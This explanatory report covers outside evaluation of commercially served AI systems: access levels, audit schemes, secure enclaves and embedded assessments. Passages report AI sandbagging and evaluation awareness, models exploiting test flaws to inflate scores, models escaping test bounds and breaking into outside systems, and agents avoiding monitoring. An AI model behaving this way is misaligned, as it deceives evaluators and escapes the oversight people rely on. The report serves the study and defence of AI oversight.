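# Outside Evaluation of AI Systems Served Through Company APIs: Access, Independence and Incident Reporting

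## Why most people use AI through a company's servers, and what outsiders can see there

Outside evaluation of AI systems is testing and review by people who do not work for the companies that build them. Third-party evaluators, as they are usually called, include university researchers, non-profit laboratories, government institutes and commercial auditors. They look for faults such as false medical advice, help with crime or leaks of private data, and they check whether a company's safety claims are true.

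Outside evaluators' main difficulty is access. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the best-known AI systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run on computers those companies control, and outsiders reach them over the internet. Outsiders can send a question and read the reply, but anything more requires the company's consent or a law that compels the company to provide it. People who want to expand this access disagree about who should be in charge: the developers, auditors working inside the companies, independent researchers with legal protection, or legislators.

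### One request, from user to reply

Suppose a man opens a chatbot app on his phone and asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. His phone does almost none of the computing. It sends the text to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's machine and receive the outputs. The company's software usually adds the earlier messages in the conversation, along with instructions the man never sees about tone, forbidden topics and when to recommend a doctor. A filter may screen the message for signs of misuse. A router may then choose which of several models will answer, so that easy questions go to models that cost less to run.

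The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. The server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through the weights. This produces many intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different replies. Before replying, many recent models generate long reasoning text, which the company may hide or shorten. Another filter may check the reply before it reaches the phone.

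The served system is the model together with its hidden instructions, filters, routing and serving software. If the reply leaves out the warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the fault could lie in the model's weights, the instructions, a filter that cut the sentence or a router that picked a weaker model. The man can't tell which, and a researcher with the same app can hardly do better. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most gave too little information about which version of a model was running and which extra filters were applied to it, and researchers often could not access the filters separately.

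A software firm can also send questions to the model through the developer's API, using its own program and its own instructions. The weights may be identical to those behind the app, but the API does not include the app's hidden instructions, so someone testing through the API is not testing exactly what app users get.

The firm can also use an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download and run. Other companies host such models for a fee. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 companies serving DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, when only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft Azure served GPT-5. Someone who uses DeepSeek through a host still depends on that company's servers, filters and settings. Only people who run the model on their own machines avoid that dependence. Outsiders can, however, download the model's weights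 and study them.

### Users, tokens and money

Whether most AI use runs on company servers depends on what one counts and on whether "company" means only the developer or any company.

Most people who use AI appear to do so through a company's servers, though the data are thin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users, all on servers that OpenAI controls. Nobody has a comparable count of people who run models at home, because a downloaded model need not send any record of its use to anyone, but their number would have to be implausibly large to change the conclusion. Only partial data are available for businesses. Vercel, which helps developers build and run applications, operates a gateway that gives customers access to many different models through one account. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are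 Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran at least one open-weight model in production in June 2026. That figure doesn't distinguish firms with a single small experiment in production from firms that have moved entirely to open-weight models, and it omits businesses that buy access elsewhere.

Tokens are easier to count, and the split between closed models (those whose weights the developer withholds) and open-weight ones changed within a year. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, the largest such gateway, for May to September 2025 and found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, covered a longer period on the same gateway and put the open-weight share at about a third by late 2025. They work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, and they thought the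 balance had settled at "roughly 30%", but it had not. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, gave the figures for autumn 2026 in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. Vercel's June and July figures come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and its August figures come from Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The September row comes second-hand from an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

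| Period | Gateway | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | nearly 9% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | Kitson |
| September 2026 | Vercel | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |
| Late September 2026 | OpenRouter | about 60% | 26% | OnlyCFO |

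So closed models no longer handle most of the tokens on either gateway, but each request still goes to a company's servers. Often that company is neither the model's developer nor based in the developer's country. Walker reports that providers with headquarters in the United States serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models.

These figures may not represent AI use beyond the gateways. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market for running language models in 2025. Its data leave out subscription chatbots, firms that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a model on their own hardware. The first two omissions hide closed-model use, and the third hides open-weight use. Nagle and Yue think the data overstate the use of open models overall, because people who sign up to a gateway want to try alternatives. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises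 en graphiques*, an analysis by the French business site JDN, hints at the same bias. It reports that OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year to summer 2026, probably because its customers mostly buy from it directly. Vercel's sample is narrower still, since it covers only production traffic from software developers who chose Vercel.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to Walker, software agents overtook humans as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly until it finishes a task. A firm that moves its agents to a cheap model can shift the token share substantially, even if nobody switches chatbots.

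Closed developers' share of spending on OpenRouter fell from over 95% in mid-2025 to about three quarters in autumn 2026, when their share on Vercel was also about three quarters. Combined with the token shares, the autumn figures imply that the average closed-model token cost about four times as much as an open-weight one on OpenRouter and about eight times as much on Vercel. These figures also exclude subscriptions and direct contracts, the largest of which go to closed developers, so the closed share of all spending is probably higher.

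For outside evaluators, what people use downloadable models for matters more than how much they use them in total. Evaluators can download the weights behind a growing share of routine machine work, but mostly cannot download those behind the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people talk to or the models that customers pay most for.

### Why the weights stay on the server

The obvious reason customers accept closed models is that they are better. Nagle and Yue measured how long the best open-weight model took to match the best closed one on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks model performance, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. The methods differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but neither suggests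 the gap has closed. The gap may be wider than the tests show. *What comes next with open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the leading laboratories' recent improvements do not register on public benchmarks.

An evaluator can wait four months and then study an open-weight model as capable as the one served through the API. This works for questions about what models of a given strength can do, but not for finding the served model's faults, since two models with the same test score can fail in quite different places.

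Capability cannot be the whole explanation. In mid-2025 the open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and on a coding test (0.52 to 0.46), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more. Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons, which their data cannot separate. Firms may have tuned their prompts to one model, wanted a large supplier to hold responsible if something went wrong, or wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. The benchmarks may also have missed qualities that customers noticed, such as reliability. The speed of the 2026 shift suggests that few of these obstacles were very strong, at least for developers on gateways.

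Even open-weight models mostly run in data centres because of the hardware they need. Qwen 235B has 235 billion weights, which fill 470 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Compression can reduce the model to about a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, but it is still far too big for a laptop. Most people would also rather open an app than run a model themselves. Specialist hosts spread the cost of the machines over many customers and focus their engineering on serving each token cheaply.

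One reason developers withhold weights is commercial. If only the developer and its partners can run a model, no rival can host the same model for less. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from models published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Companies that publish weights are therefore relying on a longer-term return.

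The other reason is security. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. When the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can suspend an account or quickly add a filter. This is a serious argument, but keeping the model on a server also protects the business, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much security influences any particular decision. The argument is weaker for training data. Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers withheld theirs because of legal risk, reputational risk and competition, which have little to do with misuse.

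### Four kinds of access

Evaluators use box metaphors to describe what they can access. The example questions here are all about the chatbot that might fail to warn about ibuprofen.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, and nothing more | Does the warning appear as often in Polish as in English? |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as token probabilities or the full reasoning text | When the warning appeared, was it close to certain or a lucky draw? |
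| White-box | The weights and activations, usually with the ability to fine-tune (train the model further) | Do the activations differ when the question looks like a safety test? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, logs and staff | Did the company's own testers notice missing warnings before release, and what did managers decide? |

The four kinds of access overlap in practice. Harrington and Vermeulen noted in 2024 that many developers offered fine-tuning through their APIs, which lets an evaluator alter a model without seeing its weights. The four kinds also can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. Someone who has the weights but has never used the app doesn't know what filters its users meet, while a black-box tester with an ordinary account may find a faulty filter in an hour. Everyone has white-box access to an open-weight model, but only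 the host has the logs, and usually only the developer has the training data.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer grants more access, it normally does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access when their audits claim to give more assurance.

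Information about real use has become a little easier to get. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared nothing about usage trends, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published studies of how people use their products. The companies chose the questions, though, and an outsider who wants to know how often the ibuprofen warning was missing last month still has to ask for the logs.

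### A two-week test and standing access

How long access lasts also matters. People often picture outside evaluation as a test before release, in which the developer gives an evaluator two weeks with a nearly finished model, the evaluator reports, and the model goes on sale. This lets the developer fix faults before any customer encounters them. But the evaluator sees only one version, without real users, and loses access after two weeks. If the company rewrites the hidden instructions a month after release, then loosens a filter a month later because customers complained about refusals, the report still describes the system as it was during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models, software and user behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading "within days or weeks".

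Standing access continues throughout a system's life on fixed terms, so an evaluator doesn't need new permission for each test. The evaluator can repeat the same ibuprofen questions after every change to the system and investigate a complaint while the evidence is recent. The fixed terms matter as much as the duration, because without them the company could end access after an embarrassing result.

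The speed at which customers change models strengthens the case for standing access. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* covers Vercel's index for November 2026, in which use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks. A careful report that takes two months to write may therefore appear after many of those customers have moved to a newer model. These figures describe paying software teams, whereas chatbot apps often change the model for their users. Standing access also requires more staff and money, and if it includes the weights, it creates another place from which someone might steal them.

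### Failures that are hard to see

The kind of access evaluators have, and how long they have it, matter most for finding faults that seldom appear in ordinary use or standard tests. Faults can stay hidden in four main ways, which need different remedies.

An outside evaluator may miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 conversations about medicines. An evaluator who runs 10,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. A service that handles ten million such conversations a day would give the dangerous advice about a hundred times daily. More testing would make the evaluator more likely to find the failure, and so would access to the company's logs, which already contain examples of it.

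A conditional fault appears only in particular circumstances, but may appear every time they occur. For example, a coding model might write sound programs except when a request mentions a certain software library, in which case it always produces the same security hole. Even ten million tests would not reveal the fault if none mentioned the library, so the evaluator needs a way to guess the trigger, perhaps from the training data.

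Anyone who judges replies one at a time will miss gradual faults. A companion chatbot might agree slightly more each week with a lonely user's belief that his family is plotting against him. Any single reply could look kind, or at worst slightly too agreeable. The harm is visible only when someone compares the first month with the sixth, so finding it takes long records or repeated testing, and a two-week test is almost certain to miss it.

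Concealed faults are those that something in the system or the company hides from the tester. A model might answer questions about dangerous chemistry badly in a test and well afterwards. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and it depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In one sense this is a conditional fault whose condition is the absence of a test. It is harder to test for than the fault in the software library case, where a tester who guesses the trigger can type it in. Here the evaluator has to make a test that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or look in its activations for signs that it is telling the two apart. A company can also leave a bad internal result out of its published report. Questioning the chatbot will not reveal that result, so the evaluator needs the test records or a member of staff willing to talk.

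## The case for assessments arranged by the developers

Developers usually choose their own assessors and set the terms, and they have a serious case for keeping it that way.

One argument for assessments arranged by developers is that they help protect trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a model's design even without the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even grey-box access can expose design details, because the token probabilities it provides can reveal the width of a model's internal layers, which the developer may not have published. A company that chooses its assessors can pick people who don't work for rivals and hold them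 to a contract.

Security is the stronger reason. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need a version that does not refuse, which developers call a helpful-only model. That version would be dangerous if malicious people got access to it, and even good testers can lose control of a model with its safeguards lowered. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted on real systems outside the bounds of cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security firm Irregular. OpenAI had agreed to work with both, so choosing testers carefully evidently doesn't remove the risk.

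Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, said in its August 2025 report on third-party assessment that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely. It added that people with both AI skills and expertise in a field such as biosecurity were even rarer.

Even skilled assessors need help from the developer's engineers. In 2023, Anthropic staff reviewed an audit of one of their models by the group now called METR, and concluded that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. The need has grown as models have become agents. An agent's results depend on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after mistakes. They also depend on how many tokens it can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party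 evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the upper limit. An evaluator with a poor harness or a small budget may therefore report that a dangerous model is safe. Preventing this takes time from the developer's engineers, who can't help every evaluator who asks.

Finally, testing methods change too fast for fixed rules. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If a law had required companies to report this measure without specifying how to treat such cheating, two honest companies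 could have reported very different numbers for similar models.

This last argument supports keeping methods flexible, but a law could do that and still take the choice of assessor away from the company. The arguments about security and engineering support are better reasons for developer control, because both depend on what a particular assessor can be trusted with and how much help it needs.

### What the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors for

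The Forum's report describes practices that its members use or have considered, but sets no binding standard. It gives three purposes for outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum thinks reruns are most useful for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, such as a finding that a model falls just short of doing AI research by itself. Reviews of test design work best early, while the developer can still change the tests. A reviewer might point out that a quiz on pathogens measures knowledge of microbiology and not the ability to make a weapon. But a design review won't catch a bug in the test code,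 and someone who reads only the safety argument can't tell whether the safeguards work as described.

To test robustness, assessors use their own methods. METR does this, as does Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and so do testers who attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum thinks confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from robustness tests. It also lets a developer's own staff run the open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original ones, which stretches the idea of outside assessment a long way.

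Supplementation is closer to consultancy. A developer brings in biologists or professional hackers because its own staff lack the expertise, the time or, in classified fields, the data. They mostly help design tests for the company's internal use and are not brought in to judge its safety claims.

Under this scheme, the developer's own tests largely determine how close a model seems to a threshold, and so how much outside scrutiny it gets. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, it will seem to need only light checking when it needs the most. Rerunning the same tests would repeat the mistake. A good design review might catch it, and a different method probably would, but the Forum treats different methods as most useful for models that already look dangerous.

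The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This is sensible for protecting weights but less so for finding a fault that nobody suspects, because the developer has to decide in advance what the assessor will need.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's external testing into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. These correspond roughly to the Forum's robustness, confirmation and supplementation.

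Before GPT-5's release, outside laboratories used their own tests to examine its skill at hacking, its capacity for deception and its ability to plan laboratory work. The concern with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was that a criminal could retrain it into something dangerous. Estimating the worst case required large training runs that few outsiders have the equipment or skill to do, so OpenAI did the runs itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This example supports the developers' case because insisting on fully independent tests would probably have produced weaker evidence.

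The expert probing was more like a structured trial. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

By default, assessors get access to models that OpenAI intends to release. When a test requires more, they may get early versions, models with fewer safeguards or the full reasoning text, and OpenAI may agree not to retain their data. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

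Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract extracts it published give it wide powers. One treats the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. Another exempts results from publicly available versions if they appear in non-commercial research. Under the second extract, an assessor who found a fault before launch would need written approval to publish it, but could publish freely after finding the same fault in the released model, which customers would already be using.

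OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers the quality of tests but not payment or publication. OpenAI wants every report to state which claim the test supports: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models. To measure a model's best performance, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind, and to compare models, they should give each one the same tasks, scoring and budget. They should also check for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, sandbagging and contamination (when a model has already seen the questions or can look up the answers). OpenAI asks evaluators of its own models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex, its coding agent, so that nobody judges the model only through a stripped-down interface.

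One of the playbook's examples shows the value of access that only the developer can provide. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to retraining that removed its abilities, or might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its replies showed little sign of sandbagging. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning text, and in 52% of samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive. Without the reasoning text, the correct answers would have looked like much stronger evidence against sandbagging than they were.

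### When both sides have secrets

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. If P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, such as the weights. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_E ∩ R_M is also non-empty, the two have a mutual privacy problem.

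An owner needs assurance that testers are staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch what they send, even though the owner doesn't usually need the test questions themselves. An API already allows this, because the questions arrive on the owner's servers.

If an evaluator's test questions end up in training data, the model may do well on the test without being any safer or more capable. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows exactly how an evaluator scores a test can tune the model to the test, much as Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test. Concerns like these led the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to test OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and keep their fully private questions away from its API. Some developers promise to retain no data, but Bucknall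 and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a way for each side to keep its secrets. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the computer's chip, which uses them to prove that it is genuine. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Anyone with the source code can rebuild that software and check that the fingerprints match.

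A test then runs as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and one of them starts the enclave on a cloud service.
2. Each checks the signed fingerprint independently.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. The software runs the questions through the model, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

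Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The other side can accept this because the system limits hidden code to an approved list of operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They also ran a private set of questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in a Singaporean context. This pilot is a real advance on a 2024 trial in which UK AISI and Anthropic used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

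The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the chipmakers not to help Google. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure evaluation of this sort as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for checks between hostile states.

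Enclaves considerably weaken the trade-secrets argument when the evaluation is a fixed set of questions. A developer could let an evaluator it distrusts run a benchmark, because the evaluator would never hold the weights. Enclaves help much less with interviews, internal records or improvised attacks in which the tester reads each reply before choosing the next question. They also require the developer to agree to put its model in one.

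### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, jointly commits the largest American developers to outside assessment but leaves them to arrange it. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. It also promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

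The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is confirmation in the Forum's terms. Controls that were too weak from the start could pass such an audit if they worked as designed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that the accord specifies no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord has no legal force, although according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

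### The company sets its own examination

OpenAI cited the accord in November 2026 when it announced pilots in which four outside organisations would assess its systems from inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) responded with the main objection to developer-arranged assessment, arguing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or set different terms for each of them. Bucknall and colleagues had already explained that evaluators accept such terms because the arrangements are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can walk away.

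Assessments arranged by the developer are more convincing when the developer wants to know the answer than when it may be hiding something. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help a bioterrorist gains nothing by hiring a poor assessor or withholding the helpful-only version. But a company that has left a bad result out of its published report has a strong reason to exclude the test records from the assessment.

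OpenAI replied in a statement to the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, as reported in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That is a fair defence of cautious first terms, but it does not justify letting the company alone decide when to relax them.

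Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, offers a better defence in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which is that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then discount Apollo's conclusions to match, though they still won't know what lay beyond those limits. Even a critic, the blogger Mowshowitz, welcomed the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) because nobody was forcing OpenAI to hold them, though he complained that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

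Developers can also point out that compelling them by law carries its own risks. Bucknall and colleagues, who want evaluators to have more protection, warn that a badly drafted requirement could reverse the imbalance of power between developers and evaluators and leave models seriously insecure.

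## The case for deep and continuing access by outside auditors

A developer that arranges its own assessment can withhold records that contradict its public claims. Many evaluators and policy researchers therefore argue that outsiders can verify a safety claim only with nonpublic evidence, such as training records, internal test results and interviews with staff. They want auditors to gather this evidence repeatedly, because the systems keep changing, and to have the right to follow up on what they find.

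Brundage and colleagues don't think it would be enough for companies to publish more, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for the part it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor might pass the public chatbot while staff use an unreleased model with far wider permissions. The chatbot might refuse harmful requests in one conversation, yet help when a program splits the job across several. Or the API might have excellent defences while the weights are poorly secured, and a thief who took them could run the model without those defences.

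Testing finished models also comes too late for some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final version could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. A model's behaviour can also change during training in ways that its final version doesn't show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3, in which the rate at which the model's reasoning text mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. If further training then removes such remarks without removing the behaviour behind them, an evaluator who sees only the last version will find nothing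 odd.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" than assessing one model at its release, at least for risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR and Apollo both do this work and would benefit from more of it, but that doesn't affect whether their argument about timing is sound.

### Four levels of assurance

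Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | What they can find | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, in several versions, with reasoning text and filters they can switch off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them is true |
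| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to one or more systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across several teams | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, practice that departs from policy | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
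| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a new way to evade the checks |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that managers followed the release rules, so the conclusion depends mainly on direct evidence and much less on what the company says.

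AAL-3 auditors can look anywhere, and one of their main tools is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it declares. For example, a company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If its records account for only 5 million, the auditors can ask about the other 2.2 million, which may be enough to hide a training run. AAL-4 adds protection against a company that falsifies its records. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

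In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

How often auditors should return depends on what they are checking. A company's safety culture changes slowly, so an annual or six-monthly review may do. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor the API's behaviour continuously. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

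### Model access, information and time

An assurance level combines things that a company can grant separately. For example, a company might share hundreds of pages of documents but give auditors only a week to read them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes model access, information and time separately, then combines them into three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

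| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to earlier versions from training and a helpful-only version; reasoning text; filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; subjects covered in safety training; the model's intended behaviour, hidden instructions and tools; statements about internal tests; the design and measured performance of filters | At least 20 working days |
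| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the software draws tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | How the model connects to tools and data; the settings used when it runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect a result); fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data and how the company selected them; design of the software around agents; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

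The paper's categories differ slightly from the four kinds of access described earlier, because it counts reasoning text as black-box access and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. It proposes the three levels as an interpretation of the EU's phrase "appropriate access".

One of the three dimensions can sometimes partly make up for another. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question, and the true rate is 1%. The evaluator would have to ask about 2,500 times to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points (0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 2,475). If the answer is one word, token probabilities give the rate in a single run, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But some gaps can't be filled this way. Even an evaluator who has all the training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger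 for bad behaviour, through black-box access.

In practice, outside evaluators had much less time than AL1 calls for. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for developers, whereas no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. As with the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation meant to measure it.

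### Auditors inside the company

The three access levels are mainly for testing a model. In an embedded assessment, auditors usually work in the developer's offices and examine how the company itself uses and controls its models. Jacob Charnock also led the September paper on this design, which sets a precise standard for access. Auditors should see what the company's own risk assessors see, or what a senior alignment researcher sees, depending on the job. (Alignment researchers work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend.)

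The two sides agree the scope in advance, in a contract that also covers security, independence and legal protection. Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessment to ask at least three things:

- whether the company's monitors catch harmful behaviour by the AI agents it uses internally, and whether anyone reviews the alerts in time
- whether those agents can get past the limits on what they may reach
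- whether models stay aligned throughout training and use, and whether today's methods will work on the next generation

Auditors would test live systems, talk to staff and read internal documents, because each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, auditors might read in a document that the company monitors all its agents, then hear about an exception from an engineer. They could check this by running an agent and seeing whether an alert appears. METR found such a gap at Anthropic, where changing one setting let agents avoid monitoring.

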